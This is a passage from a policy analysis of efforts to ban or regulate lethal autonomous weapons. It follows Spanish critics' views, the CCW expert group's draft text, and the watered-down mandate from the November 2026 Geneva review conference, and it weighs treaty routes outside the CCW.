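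Flores Giménez, who teaches constitutional law in Valencia and directs the university's human rights institute, writes that the only decent position is to ban autonomous weapons "or at least" to regulate them strictly. He would prohibit those that people cannot fully control and those for which no human chain of command is responsible. He shares Font's worry about responsibility, but his second choice, strict regulation, is close to the two-tier text that Spain has said it is ready to negotiate.

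### Parliamentary action

No resolution of the Catalan Parliament on autonomous weapons has come to light.

The same is true of motions and hearings in Spain's Congress. Rodriguez and Martins searched the Congress website by keyword and found much activity on artificial intelligence, but do not say that any of it concerned weapons. Their institute was planning a debate between Spanish and Portuguese members of parliament, with a screening of the campaign film *Immoral Code*, and intended to take the results to the campaign's partners in Geneva. It is not clear whether the debate took place.

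The coalition also asks individual members of parliament to sign a pledge. Signatories of the Spanish version, Stop Killer Robots' *Compromiso parlamentario*, declare that machines must not kill people and promise to support their governments in negotiating a new international law that guarantees meaningful human control. The published form has a blank space for signatures and lists no Spanish signatories. Even if signed, the pledge would have limited force, because it binds only the signatory and does not specify which weapons the law should prohibit.

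In June 2026 the European affairs committee of France's National Assembly reported on a more specific text, a proposed resolution calling for a legally binding treaty, with both prohibitions and regulations, and for a common European position. Pribetich, who had introduced the proposal with colleagues, presented the report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026). A similar motion in Spain's parliament would make the parties say whether the "instrument" their government is ready to negotiate should be a treaty.

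### European money for military research

On 12 September 2018, the European Parliament voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to call for a common position that would guarantee meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, according to its *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018). Members were also concerned about publicly subsidised companies.

Font sees the EU's budget as part of the problem. She told Xarxanet that the EU draws up the list of military research it subsidises. In her view, industrialised countries benefit because whoever develops the new AI prototypes will gain economic power and make other countries dependent. If she is right, European governments have a financial interest in avoiding strict limits.

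Her criticism leaves out a restriction in the EU's rules. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for this research, bars it from supporting the weapons that worry her most, lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes against people. The fund can still pay for a drone that an operator can control, and for better target recognition or navigation software. A company could later use that software in a weapon that attacks people without an operator, and the restriction on the original grant would do little to stop it.

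## The Geneva talks and other routes to a treaty, 2014 to 2026

Tica Font thinks governments achieved almost nothing in their first ten years of talks about autonomous weapons. She told Xarxanet that all they had come up with was "yes, we need to reflect on this topic". She said that no industrialised country developing the technology wanted limits on it, and named the United States, Israel, Iran, Turkey, Russia and China, as well as the Western countries as a group. She probably gave the interview in early 2024, because she mentions a debate in the UN General Assembly, which first voted on the subject in December 2023.

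Rodríguez Álvarez had blamed fewer countries in 2022: the United States, Russia and China.

Both complaints were largely fair at the time. By the end of 2026, governments had done much more than reflect on the issue, but they still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Only some of the countries on Font's list were obstructing this.

### The first ten years

CCW members first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014. Only Cuba, Pakistan, Egypt, Ecuador and the Vatican backed a ban, according to The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots*. The expert group took over the discussions in 2017. At the annual meeting in November 2018, members agreed to keep talking. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained in *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) that the talks would have less time and no clear objective.

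States at the Geneva talks agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Font's summary leaves the principles out, but this matters little because they are not binding and mostly repeat existing law.

States also failed to agree on steps towards new law at the CCW's December 2021 review conference, a larger meeting held every five years. In a press release republished by UNA-UK, a British member group, the coalition accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. This matches Rodríguez Álvarez's account except on China, whose position was less clear. In 2018 China had said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

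No country has a veto in the General Assembly, and only four states voted against the 2023 resolution. But in it the assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, so Font's remark about reflection describes it well. A year later, 161 states supported a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work soon, according to Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament, reported in *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) that at least 96 states took part in two days of UN consultations in New York in May 2025. The consultations gave countries that had not attended the Geneva talks a chance to join the discussion.

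### What the draft text would prohibit and require

In 2023 CCW members told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that delegates had met formally for 30 days over three years, and that from the second session of 2024 they had worked from a rolling text he had drafted (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

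The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It would bar states from aiming such weapons at civilians, and from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any that could not be used in line with humanitarian law. States could keep a minimum number of these banned weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The draft calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over other autonomous weapons.

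The rule about civilians only repeats existing law. The duty not to make or transfer unlawful weapons would add more, but each government would still decide whether its own weapons were lawful.

The draft would not have banned a drone merely for targeting people. An army could deploy one over the Pashtun shepherd's hillside if it believed the software distinguished fighters from civilians well enough. Even if the Geneva talks had fully succeeded, the treaty could therefore have permitted the weapons in Font's best examples. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), criticised governments for not addressing weapons that target people and insisted on a ban during negotiations.

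The text then became weaker. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in a session on 4 September 2026 that ran into the early hours of the next day. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions covered all international law. The removal of explainability and traceability is directly relevant to Font's argument that nobody can find out why a neural network made a mistake. In den Bosch pointed out that the report still requires people to be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

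The phrase "human control" was the hardest to agree on. Varella (2026) recounts in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the American delegation refused to accept it during the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In den Bosch spoke in September of "control and human judgment", a word order that may have been a way to avoid the American objection. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's immediate response that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Even so, Russia and the United States had not blocked a common description of the weapons and a requirement for human judgement, which was more than Font thought they would ever concede.

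Support for negotiating grew quickly in the same period. In September 2025, 42 states, including Spain, declared themselves ready to negotiate. Some of them had a stated military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. Varella reports that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, and 70 of those were full CCW members, more than half of the convention's 128.

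### The Review Conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026, but they had not begun negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

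Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, as Imogen Foulkes reported in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). According to Stanciuc, citing Politico, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

In the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument. It had listed 130 in its August briefing, but that total must have included countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 members. Either way, most members wanted binding rules, and over the next three days they gave up that demand in stages.

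The fullest account of how this happened is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. It follows the wording as delegates changed it behind closed doors.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 (a dozen states wanted it within a year) |
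| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
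| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates told each other in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

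Negotiators announced at 4:30 on Saturday morning that the expert group will work on an instrument and report in 2028. Members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding.

The word "elaborate" is probably the least important of these concessions. On Russia's own initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Treaty supporters lost more when they gave up the references to a protocol and to prohibitions, because a government that wants neither can now argue that nobody agreed to them.

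Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the glass was half full or half empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose country's ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026), and Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now work on an instrument, not just elements of one. But any member can still block the result in 2028, as Russia did this time.

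Font's list of unwilling countries is only partly accurate. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. France, however, wanted a document with some binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both had said the year before that they were ready to negotiate, so they did not oppose all limits, as Font had said they did, although they did not firmly support a treaty either. Rodríguez Álvarez was right about Russia and the United States. These accounts do not include China among the blocking countries, and in September its delegate had supported developing new rules, provided that everyone agreed to them.

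### Font's route around the veto

Font places her hopes in countries that buy weapons but do not develop autonomous weapons technology. She told Xarxanet that the campaign's task is to bring enough of them together in the UN's assemblies to put pressure on the others. Her model is the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to hold a conference to negotiate that treaty. The nuclear powers stayed away but could not stop the conference from adopting it in July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with one abstention.

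The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions also came from outside the CCW, but neither needed a General Assembly vote. After CCW members failed to agree on a ban, one government invited whichever states were willing to negotiate. Canada did this for landmines in 1996 and had a treaty ready to sign in 14 months. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in early 2007, and countries signed that treaty at the end of 2008. Each process needed a government willing to organise conferences and displease its allies.

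Campaigners have wanted to copy these examples for years. After the failure in 2021, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called for committed states to lead an external process, in a statement published by Amnesty International UK. Human Rights Watch (2022) gave four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty: its members lack a common purpose, decide by consensus and have no deadlines, and the forum is not reliably inclusive. The November mandate has a deadline, but the other three problems remain. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere."

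Another route, which the coalition described in its August briefing, is to use the CCW itself without unanimous agreement. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all members for their views, and if a majority agree, at least 65 of them, he must convene a conference open to every country. The 70 members that were ready to negotiate in September would have been enough. The plan's weakness is that Article 8 also provides for new protocols to be adopted in the same way as the original convention. States adopted the convention by consensus, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto over the final text.

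SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommends that states wanting an instrument build on the rolling text in whatever forum they choose, so none of these routes would mean starting again. Supporters working outside the Geneva talks could restore the passages that Russia and the United States had removed and add the missing ban on weapons that target people.

### A treaty without the main military powers

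Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly refuse to join such a treaty. Critics can argue that the treaty would bind only countries that had no plans to use these weapons.

Recent withdrawals from other weapons treaties have strengthened this objection. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have all left the landmine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the one on cluster munitions. They left because of the threat from Russia, a reason that ThePrint, an Indian news site, also gave for the landmine withdrawals. These countries accepted a ban while they felt safe and dropped it once they thought they might need the weapons. A frightened government could leave a killer robots treaty just as easily, and Russia's neighbours would have good reason not to sign one.

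But the idea that a treaty need not bind countries that don't develop the weapons fits nuclear weapons much better than drones. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A middle-ranking country that signed the nuclear ban gave up weapons it could hardly have obtained, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would cover ones it could order next year. Font's majority would therefore matter more to this treaty than a similar majority did to the nuclear ban in 2017, but it would be harder to assemble because each member would have more to lose.

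Supporters of these treaties also argue that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even countries outside it become reluctant to make or use it. Some evidence supports this. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the ban. About 160 countries remain in the landmine treaty despite the withdrawals. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and landmines in 2024. The stigma seems to have reduced ordinary trade and production, but it did not prevent these transfers to a friendly country fighting for survival.

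Stigma would probably be weaker still for autonomous weapons. Investigators can dig up a landmine and photograph it, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a pilot, and an army accused of breaking the ban could say that a soldier had pressed the button. Stigma would work best against weapons sold openly as autonomous, which would at least fit Font's interest in buyers.

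### The defence of the CCW

Diplomats who want to keep the talks in Geneva point out that the military powers take part in the CCW. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate called it the best possible platform and said moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The British delegate called it "uniquely suited" to the work and stressed the need for legal, military and technical expertise. In den Bosch argued that the consensus report proved the CCW's value.

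Russia's praise is easy to discount, because in the same speech its delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restrictions, and Russia can block them in the CCW. Britain, too, was among the countries that reportedly resisted binding rules two months later. The September report is better evidence, because a treaty made only by willing states could not have secured Russian and American agreement to any requirement for human judgement. But that agreement took major concessions. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute, and predicted that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing.

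Supporters of a treaty can pursue both routes at once. CCW members discussed a weaker protocol on cluster munitions, which the United States wanted, during Norway's process and for three years after countries signed the resulting treaty. The protocol would have allowed newer types that the treaty bans. Members of the treaty helped to defeat it in 2011, partly because they feared it would make those weapons respectable again. Countries that negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW would have the same reason to keep attending its expert group until 2028.
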